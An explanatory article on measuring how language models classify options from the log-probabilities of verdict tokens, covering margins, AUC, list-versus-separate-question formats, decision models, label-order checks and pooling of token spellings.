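# Reading a language model's log-probabilities to see how it classifies options: extraction, AUC and threshold sweeps

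## What a log-probability readout measures

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then selects one token from that distribution. In a log-probability readout, an experimenter asks the model a question with two permitted one-word answers and records the probability the model assigns to each word, regardless of which one it would have output.

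Researchers use such readouts to study how a model classifies things, such as whether it treats a statement as true, a patient as high-risk, or a text as machine-written. Often they want to know which candidates, or *options*, the model treats as members of a set. Each option has a *gold label*, which is its correct status as a member or non-member, decided independently of the model. Researchers ask the model one question per option, read off one number for each, and use the numbers to rank the options from most to least likely to be a member.

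### From a prompt to probabilities

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes how a language model processes a prompt. The model splits the prompt into tokens and passes them through several dozen layers. In each layer, it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every position in the prompt. The state at a position can depend on the states at earlier positions but not later ones, so any information that affects the answer has to reach the last position, just before the answer begins. After the final layer, the model converts the state at that position into one score, called a *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary.

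A logit means nothing alone. It can be any real number, and adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the model's output unchanged. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{w} e^{z_w}$$

where $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and the sum $Z$, the normaliser, runs over the whole vocabulary. In standard decoding, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) sets it out, the model samples the next token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding skips the sampling and takes the most probable token. The *log-probability* of a token is the natural logarithm of $p(v)$, which works out as $z_v - \log Z$. It is 0 for a token that is certain to come next, about −0.69 for a token with probability one half, and about −4.6 for a token with probability one in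 a hundred.

### One question per option, one margin per question

To apply this to a set, the experimenter writes one prompt for each option, changing only the option. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of categories this way, with questions such as "Is it true that a poodle is a mammal?", and compared the probabilities of Yes and No. Other studies use True and False, or High and Low. These answer tokens are the *verdict tokens*, and the natural pair for set membership is In and Out.

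The *margin* of an option $x$ is the log-probability of the "in" verdict minus the log-probability of the "out" verdict:

$$m(x) = \log p(\text{In} \mid x) - \log p(\text{Out} \mid x)$$

Both verdicts are candidates for the same next token after the same prompt, so they share one normaliser. Writing out the two log-probabilities shows what becomes of it:

$$m(x) = (z_{\text{In}} - \log Z) - (z_{\text{Out}} - \log Z) = z_{\text{In}} - z_{\text{Out}}$$

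For two single tokens, the margin is the difference of their logits. If In has a logit of 21.4 and Out a logit of 16.3, the margin is 5.1, regardless of the other tokens' logits. (When a verdict has several spellings, their probabilities must be summed before taking the logarithm, so the margin is no longer a difference of two logits.) The cancellation also removes information about how much probability the two options have in total. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 give a margin of about 1.1, and so do probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, although in the second case the model is almost certain to print some other word.

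Many studies report a probability instead of a margin. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) defines its score as the probability of the positive answer after normalising over the two answer tokens alone. It shows that this equals $\sigma(z_+ - z_-)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the sigmoid function and $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the logits of the positive and negative answers. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods of explaining model behaviour, likewise divides the probability of Yes-like tokens by the total for Yes-like and No-like tokens. The sigmoid always increases with the margin, so both scores rank the options in the same order. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) computes both for each patient and notes that their rankings match.

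The choice of scale does affect how visible the differences are. Language models often put most of the probability on one verdict. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral judgments, 59 per cent of the test cases had a probability of "acceptable" below 0.1, where a clear shift on the logit scale hardly changes the probability. The log-probability of a single verdict is insensitive at the opposite end, near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that going from 99 per cent to 99.9999 per cent changes it by only 0.01. The margin compares both verdicts and has neither problem. If the two words share all the probability between them, the same step raises the margin from 4.6 to 13.8. Whether a difference at such extreme values reflects anything about the options has to be tested empirically.

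### What the printed answer leaves out

Under forced choice, the decoder may choose only between the two verdict tokens and takes the likelier one. It prints In when the margin is positive and Out when the margin is negative. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, state as a proposition that the forced-choice answer gives only the sign of the margin. Forced choice therefore applies a *threshold* of zero, and margins of 0.1 and 9 produce the same word.

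An invented example shows how much this can hide. A project has eight files, four of which make up its report generator. A user tells a coding assistant that it may edit only those four. An experimenter then asks the model whether each file in turn is In (the assistant may edit it) or Out (it may not). The margins below are also made up.

| File | Gold label | Margin | Two-way probability of In | Forced-choice answer |
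|---|---|---|---|---|
| report.py | in | 5.1 | 0.994 | In |
| charts.py | in | 4.2 | 0.985 | In |
| tables.py | in | 3.9 | 0.980 | In |
| export.py | out | 3.1 | 0.957 | In |
| style.css | in | 2.6 | 0.931 | In |
| database.py | out | 2.2 | 0.900 | In |
| deploy.yml | out | 1.5 | 0.818 | In |
| secrets.env | out | 0.7 | 0.668 | In |

The margins rank the eight files almost correctly. Three permitted files have the highest margins and three forbidden files have the lowest. The only error is that style.css, which is permitted, scores below export.py, which is forbidden. But all eight margins are above zero, so the model printed In for every file and was right about four, the same score it would get if it had never seen the instruction.

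Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters to verify 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES to every one, but its margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case outscores a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Someone who looked only at the answers would have concluded that the model could not tell valid conclusions from invalid ones.

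Graded scores, such as log-probabilities and logits, can show effects too small to change the word a model outputs. Activation patching overwrites some of a model's internal states with states saved from another prompt, and the result typically falls somewhere between the outputs for the two original prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) therefore track the logits of the competing answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome". *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry in a competition on detecting false statements about images, gives a similar reason for reading next-token probabilities, which distinguish a weak preference for True from a strong one. Reading them also meant that the system no longer had to interpret generated text.

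The sign of the margin is guaranteed to match the model's answer only under forced choice. A model that generates freely can pick any token in its vocabulary, not just one of the two options. When Villuri and colleagues let a larger model, with 8 billion parameters, answer the logic questions in free text, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. A subtler mismatch arises when the experimenter compares the wrong pair of tokens. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) audited a readout for the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5-7B that compared the tokens for lower-case "yes" and "no". Across 9,000 questions, the model always printed the capitalised forms, which are different tokens. On the hardest third of the questions, the lower-case margin was computed correctly but gave yes for 924 of the 1,644 questions that the model answered "No".

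### Answers, scores and probes

"How the model classifies the files" can therefore refer to the printed answer or to the margin, and these can disagree. It can also refer to information in the model's hidden states, the internal states from which the logits are eventually computed. Researchers look for this information with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the hidden states. In a typical example, Laubrock recorded the hidden state at the last position of each prompt, fitted a logistic regression to predict the gold label from it, and tested the regression on held-out material. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the label that a weighted sum can extract.

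A margin uses the model's own output weights, so it needs no training, whereas a probe has to be trained on labelled examples. The probe's weights are fitted to draw the researcher's distinction, which the model might not use when it answers.

Villuri and colleagues measured the printed answers, the log-probability margins and a probe on the same 1,200 logic questions. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the printed answers were at chance, while the margins had an AUC of 0.887 and the probe had an AUC of 0.964. So most of the information the probe could recover was also in the output scores, and it was lost only when those scores were converted to a word. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the margin and the probe were nearly equal, with AUCs of 0.980 and 0.989.

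Laubrock found a much wider gap. He asked open-weight models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and scored each text by the difference in log-probability between the two answers. His probes separated the two classes well, as did simple classifiers that count words and word pairs. The models' own scores separated them poorly, and often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than the AI texts. Changing the threshold can neither cause nor correct a reversed ranking. A model's hidden states can therefore contain the relevant information even when its log-probability margin classifies poorly, so the margin is not a complete record of what the model represents.

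The margin also depends on the question. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing a model's knowledge of language, asking it for a judgment and reading the probability it gives to the sentences or words themselves. The judgments were generally worse, and Hu and Levy conclude that a failure under questioning does not establish that the model lacks the knowledge. A readout of In and Out falls between these two methods. Their warning applies to it too, because the probabilities it reads are those of an answer to a question about the option.

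Rodriguez and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B answered No to "Do you think olives are fruit?", yet "fruit" was its most likely next word when it completed a sentence saying that olives are a kind of something. Conversely, the model gave Yes a higher probability than No when asked whether poodles are mammals, but gave "mammal" a fairly low probability as a continuation of "A poodle is a kind of". Across all the category questions, the two scores had a correlation of 0.76, but much of that came from the difference between correct and incorrect pairs. The correlation was 0.55 among the correct pairs alone and 0.45 among the incorrect ones. The two scores therefore order the same items noticeably differently, even though both come from the output probabilities of one model.

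### The origin of the practice in P(True)

Asking a model about one proposed answer at a time and reading the probability of "True" goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The study began with ordinary multiple-choice questions and found that the largest models were well *calibrated*. For instance, about 70 per cent of the answers to which a model gave a probability of 70 per cent were correct. But a model can be well calibrated on such questions by comparing the options with one another, so Kadavath and colleagues wanted to find out whether it could also identify correct options when asked about each one separately.

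"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" first replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above". Accuracy dropped sharply, and even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely. The paper therefore switched to a format in which the prompt gave a question and a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability of the label "(A)", rather than of the word "True", is called P(True).

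*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* tested the true/false format on the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer from each question in a large collection of benchmarks. The 52-billion-parameter model was again well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near the extremes. The models were worse at judging answers they had written themselves. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True), the probability a model assigns to an answer being true, was usually close to 50 per cent and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the separation of right answers from wrong ones, which suggests that the two are distinct properties.

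P(True) is still used. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) applies it to open models that decide whether to answer or abstain. The prompt stated a probability that the answer was correct, and in two of the model families, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the model's own P(True) had about as much weight in the decision as the stated probability. P(True) therefore seems to affect what at least those models do.

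### Ranking and knowledge of a boundary

Deciding which options belong to a set is harder for a model than the tests of 2022 were. A correct answer and a random wrong one may differ greatly, but members and non-members of a set can closely resemble each other, and one misclassified option makes the whole set wrong. *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (2026) tested Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities over supplied choices instead of generating text, on lists of candidate answers to arithmetic problems. Jev's scores had an AUC of 0.985, but it classified every candidate correctly in only 88 of 200 lists.

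Researchers who report a high AUC often want to conclude that the model can do more than order the options, and that it has *boundary knowledge*, an internal representation of which options belong to the set and where the dividing line falls. In the example of the eight invented files, a good ranking has at least two possible explanations. The model may score each file by whether the user's instruction covers it, with a general lean towards In that lifts all the margins above zero. Or it may score each file by how harmless an edit would ordinarily be, regardless of the instruction, so that a file of charts would always score high and a file of passwords low. The table fits both explanations. They would predict different rankings if the user changed the permissions, say by opening deploy.yml to edits and closing charts.py, and the experimenter asked the same eight questions again.

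## Asking for a verdict on each option

In the invented example, the experimenter asked a separate question about each of eight files, and the model answered In or Out. The experimenter could instead show the model all eight files in one prompt and ask which ones the assistant may edit, or keep the separate questions but have the model answer A or B. Each format produces a probability for each file, but the probabilities mean different things.

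### One question per option, or one list for all

If we ask about each file separately, the model divides its probability between two verdicts on that file. Its answer about charts.py doesn't limit its answer about tables.py, so every file can have a probability near 1. If we ask it to choose from a list, it divides a total of 1 among all eight files. Either format can use letters, which stand for the two verdicts in a separate question and for the files in a list.

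List probabilities typically come from a softmax over the options instead of the whole vocabulary. If the model gives option $i$ a score $s_i$, the share of that option in a list of $n$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j}}$$

The table below applies this formula to the invented margins for the eight files, assuming the model would score each file the same in both formats.

| File | Gold label | Probability of In, separate question | Share of the list |
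|---|---|---|---|
| report.py | in | 0.994 | 0.495 |
| charts.py | in | 0.985 | 0.201 |
| tables.py | in | 0.980 | 0.149 |
| export.py | out | 0.957 | 0.067 |
| style.css | in | 0.931 | 0.041 |
| database.py | out | 0.900 | 0.027 |
| deploy.yml | out | 0.818 | 0.014 |
| secrets.env | out | 0.668 | 0.006 |

Both columns rank the files in the same order. But style.css, which the assistant may edit, has a share of only 0.041, about a third of the 0.125 it would get from an even split. The shares add up to 1, so a threshold above 0.5 can never select more than one option. Two members of a set can average at most 0.5 each, and four at most 0.25, however sure the model is of each one.

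The shares also contain no information about how many options belong to the set. The separate probabilities add up to 7.2, which is the number of permitted files they imply (the true number is four), but the shares always add up to 1. If every score were lower by 4, the separate questions would produce two Ins instead of eight, but the shares would not change, because the factor $e^{-4}$ cancels. A share is therefore closer to the probability that the model would pick an option if it could pick only one than to the probability that the option belongs to the set.

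### Decision models

The distinction matters in practice because companies now sell decision models, such as TypeSafe AI's Jev, that return shares of this kind. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) describes three kinds of question that a program can ask them: a choice among named options, a level on an ordered scale, and a yes or no. Jev introduced this interface, and Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions offer similar ones.

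TypeSafe does not disclose how Jev works, but an ordinary language model can do the same job with little change. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a decision model from the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B by keeping only the logits of the option labels at the first answer token. They then trained the model to give immediately the distribution it would otherwise reach after a chain of reasoning. It answered 79.2 per cent of 10,938 benchmark questions correctly, compared with 78.4 per cent for Jev.

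*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) collects what the providers say about these probabilities. According to TypeSafe's documentation, a choice with a higher probability should be more likely to be correct, and one of its examples uses a threshold of 0.25 to pick two correct choices from three. OpenAI also recommends thresholds, for routing and filtering.

On questions with one correct answer, the providers' claims are reasonably accurate. Munot measured the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between a model's confidence and its success rate, and found values from 1 to 14 percentage points across the three models. Duan and colleagues found an error of about 5 points for Jev on their benchmark.

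Even so, Jev can favour the top option too strongly. Duan and colleagues wrote 100 problems in which stated counts fixed the probability of each of four labels. Jev picked the most likely label every time, but gave it 89 per cent on average, when its true probability averaged 36 per cent. The higher figure may have reflected Jev's confidence that the label was the most likely one, which would be reasonable. But someone who reads the numbers as the probabilities of the four labels will be badly misled about the other three.

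### Several correct choices in one list

Munot's main experiment tested how the three decision models share probability when a list has several correct choices. It used three existing datasets:

- MetaTool asks which software tools would solve a user's request. Munot used the 497 requests with two correct tools.
- HotpotQA asks which of up to ten passages support the answer to a question. All 7,405 questions have two such passages.
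- ECtHR asks which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a state violated in a court case. In 192 cases the answer is two to four articles.

The instructions asked for every correct choice, so the models had no reason to think that only one was wanted.

One HotpotQA question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older. One passage gives Rubin's date of birth and another gives Sharapova's, and the answer needs both. Jev gave Rubin's passage 0.93 and Sharapova's 0.07, and the other two models were just as lopsided. The softmax formula produces this split when the two scores differ by only 2.6, about the distance between report.py and style.css in the invented example, so the 0.07 need not mean that Jev nearly rejected Sharapova's passage.

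This was typical. On average, the highest-scoring correct choice got 55 to 74 percentage points more probability than the lowest-scoring correct choice, depending on the model and dataset. The models ranked every correct choice above every wrong one in 52 to 85 per cent of the lists. Yet in 28 to 50 per cent of these perfectly ranked lists, at least one correct choice got a probability below $1/n$, which is what each choice would get if the model had no preference.

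The second choice had a low probability largely because the first was also in the list. When Munot removed the top correct choice and sent the list again, the average probability of the next correct choice rose from 0.11–0.19 to 0.53–0.71. This is roughly the result of dividing the removed choice's probability among the remaining choices in proportion to their original probabilities.

Munot points out that a gap between two correct choices may not be an error, because one passage may be more relevant than the other. So Munot also built lists of five copies of one correct choice, which differed only in a random name and their position. Each copy should get 0.2, but the mean gap between the highest and lowest copy was 17 to 26 points for Jev, 37 to 77 for Liquid d1 and 51 to 79 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

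Random variation would produce some gap, since the measure compares the highest and lowest of five numbers, but it would not produce the strong position effect that Munot found. Liquid d1 chose the first copy in 97 or 98 per cent of its answers on every dataset. GPT-6 Luna Decisions did so in 98 per cent on two datasets and 76 per cent on the third. Jev chose the first copy in 66 per cent of its HotpotQA answers but the last copy in 56 per cent of its ECtHR answers.

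An ordinary position check could have missed this. When Munot moved the only correct tool from first to tenth place in a MetaTool list, the accuracy of Jev and Liquid d1 changed by 2 and 4 points. Position matters little when one option is clearly best, but much more when several are equally good, as is normal in a set.

Lists with no correct choice illustrate the cancellation in the softmax formula. Jev and Liquid d1 answered all of them, with a mean confidence between 0.49 and 0.87. Adding a "none of the above" option helped in easy cases. All three models chose it in at least 93 per cent of lists made up of unrelated options, but in only 7 to 37 per cent of the legal cases, where the wrong articles were plausible.

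### Separate questions as a remedy

If the fixed total causes the problem, asking about each option separately should fix it. Munot tested this by giving the same decision models a yes/no question about each option, such as whether a passage supports the answer. For both formats, Munot swept a threshold from 0 to 1 and recorded the best *exact-set accuracy*, the share of examples in which every correct option scores above the threshold and every wrong one scores below it.

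| Dataset | Model | Separate questions | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool | Jev | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| MetaTool | Liquid d1 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| MetaTool | GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| HotpotQA | Jev | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | Liquid d1 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| ECtHR | Jev | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| ECtHR | Liquid d1 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| ECtHR | GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.38 | 0.54 |

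Separate questions did worse than lists in eight of the nine comparisons. Their best accuracies ranged from 0.24 to 0.54, against 0.34 to 0.64 for lists. The exception, Liquid d1 on ECtHR, used 192 cases, and the confidence intervals for its two formats overlap. All the figures are optimistic, because Munot chose each threshold on the same examples used to score it. The best thresholds for lists were between 0.02 and 0.08, far below the 0.25 in TypeSafe's example. For separate questions, they ranged from 0.05 to 0.63. At a threshold of 0.5, which is the same as taking the model's own yes or no, separate questions had an exact-set accuracy between 0.07 and 0.49.

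Part of the loss came from worse ranking. On HotpotQA, Liquid d1 ranked both supporting passages above all the others in 85 per cent of lists, but in only 55 per cent of examples when it judged the passages one at a time. This is probably because HotpotQA questions combine facts from two passages, and the relevance of one may be clear only after reading the other. The ranking worsened much less on ECtHR, where an article of the Convention can be judged on its own.

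Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, describes the same problem in school science tests. Whether a puppy is the answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" depends on the other options. Borchmann used a language model to estimate that 21 per cent of questions in the easier half of a well-known benchmark, and 31 per cent in the harder half, are like this. Showing Llama 3.1 70B all the options at once, instead of one at a time, raised its accuracy on the harder half from 64 to 93 per cent. The one-at-a-time format scored the text of each answer instead of asking for a yes or no, so the size of the gain may not carry over to verdicts, but verdicts on separate options have the same problem when a question requires comparing them. Separate questions suit a criterion that each option meets or fails by itself, such as whether the user's instruction covers a file.

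The wording of the criterion also matters. Munot tried three versions of the yes/no question for the tennis example. The models gave yes a probability between 0.00 and 0.14 when asked whether Sharapova's passage "supports the answer", and between 0.52 and 0.96 when asked whether it has information that answers part of the question. The low figures are defensible, since a single birth date does not establish who is older. Some of the apparent failure of separate questions may therefore come from a criterion that did not match the gold labels. Munot tried the alternatives only on this question, and notes that they differ in meaning as well as wording. A looser criterion can also admit irrelevant passages. When the question was whether a passage is needed, GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave one of them a probability of 0.80.

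Asking about each option separately has worked better elsewhere. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested seven small open models on "select all that apply" questions, comparing a threshold on the probabilities of the option letters with a yes/no question about each option. Yes/no questions raised the share of completely correct answers from 3 to 25 per cent for Phi3-7B and from 6 to 26 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. Four other models gained about two points or less. A distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 fell from 9 per cent to almost zero because it answered yes to nearly every option. Yes/no questions also needed more than nine times as many model runs.

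The two studies suggest that asking about each option separately removes the constraint on the total probability but doesn't make a model good at recovering sets. How much it helps depends on how bad the list probabilities were and whether the model needs to see the other options.

### Knowing the members and knowing how many there are

Xu and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to what they call *count bias*, a tendency to select the wrong number of options, usually too few. Of the 27 models they tested, OpenAI's o3 scored best, with 41.8 per cent of its answers completely correct. Most of the options the larger models selected were right, but no model selected the right number more than 48 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1 70B selected about one option too few on average.

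When Xu and colleagues told three of the models how many options were correct, the average share of completely correct answers rose from 33 to 54 per cent. Telling them only the average number of correct options per question across the benchmark lowered that share to 27 per cent. Instructing the models to examine the options one by one within a single prompt did not help, and made them select even fewer options.

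If the prompt states that there are three members, the model only has to rank the right three options highest. This tests how the model orders the options rather than where it places the boundary between members and non-members, so an experimenter who wants to study the boundary should leave the number of members out of the prompt.

Xu and colleagues also propose a decoding method, Choice Funnel, that avoids setting one threshold for the whole list. The model picks the most probable option, the program removes it, and the model picks again from the rest, until it chooses "none of the above" or a confidence rule stops it. Munot's removal experiment helps explain why this works, since a correct option becomes much more probable once a stronger one is removed. Choice Funnel produced a larger number of completely correct answers than yes/no questions did for all seven open models, using about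 a third as many runs. It is less useful for studying how a model ranks options, because each pick comes from a different list and the probabilities can't be compared directly.

### What letters add

Letters are convenient to read because each is usually a single token, so options with long and short descriptions can be compared directly. Scoring the descriptions instead can fail badly. Rafe and Das had Qwen3.5-9B sort requests into 150 categories, and its accuracy was 0.782 when they scored a short key for each category but 0.105 when they scored the category descriptions.

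The drawback is an extra step at which the model can fail. If A stands for In and B for Out, the model must judge the file and then match its judgement to the right letter.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, looked for these two steps inside Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They gave the models four-option science questions and trained probes on the hidden states at two places in the prompt, just after the last option and just before the answer letter. To separate an answer from its letter, they reassigned the letters at random while leaving the answer texts in place. After the last option, probes on the middle layers could recover the winning answer's position in the list, but not its new letter. Just before the answer letter, the reverse was true in the late layers.

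Activation patching gave similar results. Overwriting the part of the state that the probes read had a negligible effect after the last option but a large effect at the final token before the letter. The models apparently select an answer first and attach the letter later.

The separation is not complete, however, because some information tied to the letters is present early on. Wong and colleagues also found a one-dimensional correctness signal at the end of each option, and they copied it from one prompt into another in which the letters had moved. Matching options by letter restored 87 per cent of the original answer's logit advantage in Llama and 45 per cent in Qwen, while matching them by text restored almost none. The study covers two fairly small models and questions with a single right answer, and applying its findings to In and Out verdicts is an extrapolation.

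### Swapping the order and the labels

A simple check is to ask every question twice, once with A for In and once with A for Out. Suppose that the evidence about an option contributes an amount $c$ to the margin in favour of In, and that the model also has a preference $b$ for the letter A, whatever it stands for. The two margins are then

$$m_1 = c + b, \qquad m_2 = c - b$$

The average of the two margins recovers $c$, and half their difference gives $b$. The two orders produce opposite verdicts when the letter preference is larger than the evidence ($|b| > |c|$). If $b$ is the same for every option, it shifts all the margins in each order equally and leaves their ranking intact, but if it varies between options, it damages the ranking too. Real models may not simply add the two influences, but the experimenter can still check whether the half-differences are similar across options.

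A model's preference for one letter can easily outweigh the content of the options. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct about 32 invented cases, such as whether a person had authorised a registration or permitted a disclosure. They compared the logits of A and B with the options in both orders. When the prompt gave only the text of the records, without separate fields for their source, the two orders led to opposite answers in 27 of the 32 cases. When each record carried a source label, the answers were still opposite in 19. The model followed the answer format, since its most probable next token was A or B in every prompt.

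The published totals imply that the model was right whenever the two orders agreed. When the orders disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of the two answers is right. With source labels, 45 of the 64 answers were correct, and the 19 disagreements account for 19 of those correct answers. The other 26 must come from the 13 cases in which the orders agreed, which have two answers each, so the model was right in all 13. The same arithmetic shows that it was right in all five cases of agreement without source labels.

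Consistent answers can still be wrong. Alpay and Alpay also ran the cases with five copies of a false summary added to the labelled records. The orders then agreed in eight cases, but by the same calculation the model was right in only four. Agreement between orders shows that the letters did not decide the answer, but it does not show what did. This model is also very small by current standards, so its rate of disagreement is weak evidence about larger ones.

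An option's name can influence a decision model regardless of the description beside it, because words like "billing" have their own associations. Rafe and Das therefore give most options neutral names. They also designed a test for yes/no questions that changes only the names of the two answers, not their descriptions or order. The names are no and yes in their usual sense, the same two words swapped, the digits 0 and 1, or two random five-letter strings. For each version, they count how many decisions flip relative to the usual wording and recompute the AUC.

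Both measures are necessary because decisions can flip for two reasons. All the margins may have moved past zero together, which leaves the AUC unchanged, or the options may have changed places in the ranking. Rafe and Das also repeat identical requests to Jev, whose answers can vary from one call to the next, to avoid mistaking ordinary variation for an effect of the names.

Small changes in presentation can affect results, and the direction of the effect is hard to predict. In the same benchmark, the decision model this-that-model-1.0 gained 6.8 points on the task with 150 categories when each category was presented with only a description instead of a key and a description, but it lost about one point on another task. Xu and colleagues found that three models gave completely correct answers to 33 per cent of questions when the options were marked with capital letters, 31 per cent with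 lower-case letters and 36 per cent with digits.

### A procedure for asking

For a set such as the eight files, these findings lead to the following procedure.

1. Write the rule for membership into the prompt, in the same words for every option, and make sure that the gold labels follow from it. "The user's instruction permits the assistant to edit this file" is a usable rule, and "this file is relevant" is not. Leave out the number of members. If the rule requires comparison, show the whole list in every prompt but ask about one option at a time.
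2. Ask about every option in both orders, "In or Out" and "Out or In". If the answers are letters, use both assignments of letters to verdicts.
3. Repeat the questions with other verdict words, such as Yes and No, and with at least one pair that has no everyday meaning. A negated question, which asks whether a file is off limits, tests the same thing more severely.
4. If the model runs on a provider's server, send some identical prompts several times to find out how much the answers vary by themselves.
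5. Save the scores of both verdicts for every option in every variant, and report all the variants. Alpay and Alpay published the results for both orders instead of the better one. An experimenter who picks the wording with the highest AUC after seeing the gold labels has fitted the prompt to the answers.

Testing the eight files with two orders and three pairs of words takes 48 prompts. For each prompt, the model outputs a logit for every token in its vocabulary.

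## Turning logits into one score per option

A model's vocabulary often has more than a hundred thousand tokens, so 48 prompts about eight files produce millions of logits. The experimenter has to find the few logits per prompt that correspond to the verdicts, at the right position. Mistakes here rarely cause an error message and instead produce plausible numbers that measure something else.

### The position where the verdict is due

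Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, the *chat template*, in which special tokens mark where the system instructions, the user's message and the assistant's reply begin. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of tokenisation in multiple-choice tests, used these tokens in its prompts for instruction-tuned models but not for base models, which have not had this training. The tokens differ between model families, so it is safest to use the template that comes with the model. The prompt should end with the marker that opens the assistant's reply, so that the logits at that position predict the first token of the answer.

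Some experimenters also write the opening of the reply themselves, which is called *prefilling*. Mills and colleagues ended one model's prompt with "Answer:" in the assistant's turn, which makes Yes or No a natural next word. The readout position is then the last prefilled token. Whether the prefilled text ends with a space matters, because most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it and treat "Yes" and " Yes" as different tokens. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) notes that for Qwen3-8B, "Yes" is natural just after an opening quotation mark, while " Yes" may be natural in mid-sentence.

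*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives an example of reading probabilities at the wrong position. It examines language models that judge evidence and seldom return verdicts such as CONFLICTING, although their instructions allow them. A first attempt to read the verdict probabilities used a position where the main alternatives to the model's chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of continuing text. The other three verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, which correspond to probabilities below one in ten billion. The model was not choosing between verdicts at that position, so these values were not evidence of extreme confidence, though they could easily be mistaken for it.

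The position where the logits are read can also shift without anyone noticing. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions with YES or NO. To compare the judge's verdict probabilities with a probe on its hidden states, they had to run every judging prompt a second time. Their software stops if it cannot reproduce the original prompt exactly, because a different tokenizer or prefilled opening would move the readout to another token.

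### Collecting the spellings of each verdict

A model can write the same verdict in several ways, such as "In", " In" and "in", and each is a separate token. Let $I$ be the set of tokens that spell the "in" verdict and $O$ the set that spell the "out" verdict. The margin is then

$$m(x) = \log \sum_{v \in I} p(v \mid x) - \log \sum_{v \in O} p(v \mid x) = \log \sum_{v \in I} e^{z_v} - \log \sum_{v \in O} e^{z_v}$$

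The normaliser still cancels, because it divides every term in both sums. The operation on the right, which exponentiates, adds and takes the logarithm, is called *log-sum-exp*. Computed literally it can fail, since in 32-bit arithmetic the exponential of any number above about 88.7 is too large to store. The standard remedy is to subtract the largest logit first and add it back afterwards:

$$\log \sum_{v} e^{z_v} = a + \log \sum_{v} e^{z_v - a}, \qquad a = \max_v z_v$$

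*JET* (2026) scores candidate answers by the probability of their text and uses the same technique to compute log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* pools five spellings of True ("True" and "true", each with and without a leading space, and "TRUE"), does the same for False, and scores a statement by the difference between the two pooled values.

In the invented example, style.css had a margin of 2.6. The model might have arrived at it like this:

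| Token | Verdict | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In" | in | 0.700 | −0.36 |
| " In" | in | 0.140 | −1.97 |
| "in" | in | 0.035 | −3.35 |
| " Out" | out | 0.040 | −3.22 |
| "Out" | out | 0.020 | −3.91 |
| "out" | out | 0.005 | −5.30 |

The "in" spellings add up to 0.875 and the "out" spellings to 0.065. The logarithms of these sums are −0.13 and −2.73, so the margin is 2.60. Comparing only "In" with "Out" would have given $\log(0.700/0.020) = 3.56$. If the other margins stayed the same, this would lift style.css above export.py, whose margin is 3.1, and make the ranking of the eight files look perfect. An incomplete list of spellings shifts some options more than others, so it can change the AUC as well as the forced-choice answers.

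Some researchers use the most probable spelling instead of the sum. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* does this for the versions with and without a space. For $k$ spellings, log-sum-exp exceeds the largest log-probability by at most $\log k$, which is 0.69 for two. The sum is easier to interpret because it is the probability that the next token is the verdict in any of the listed spellings.

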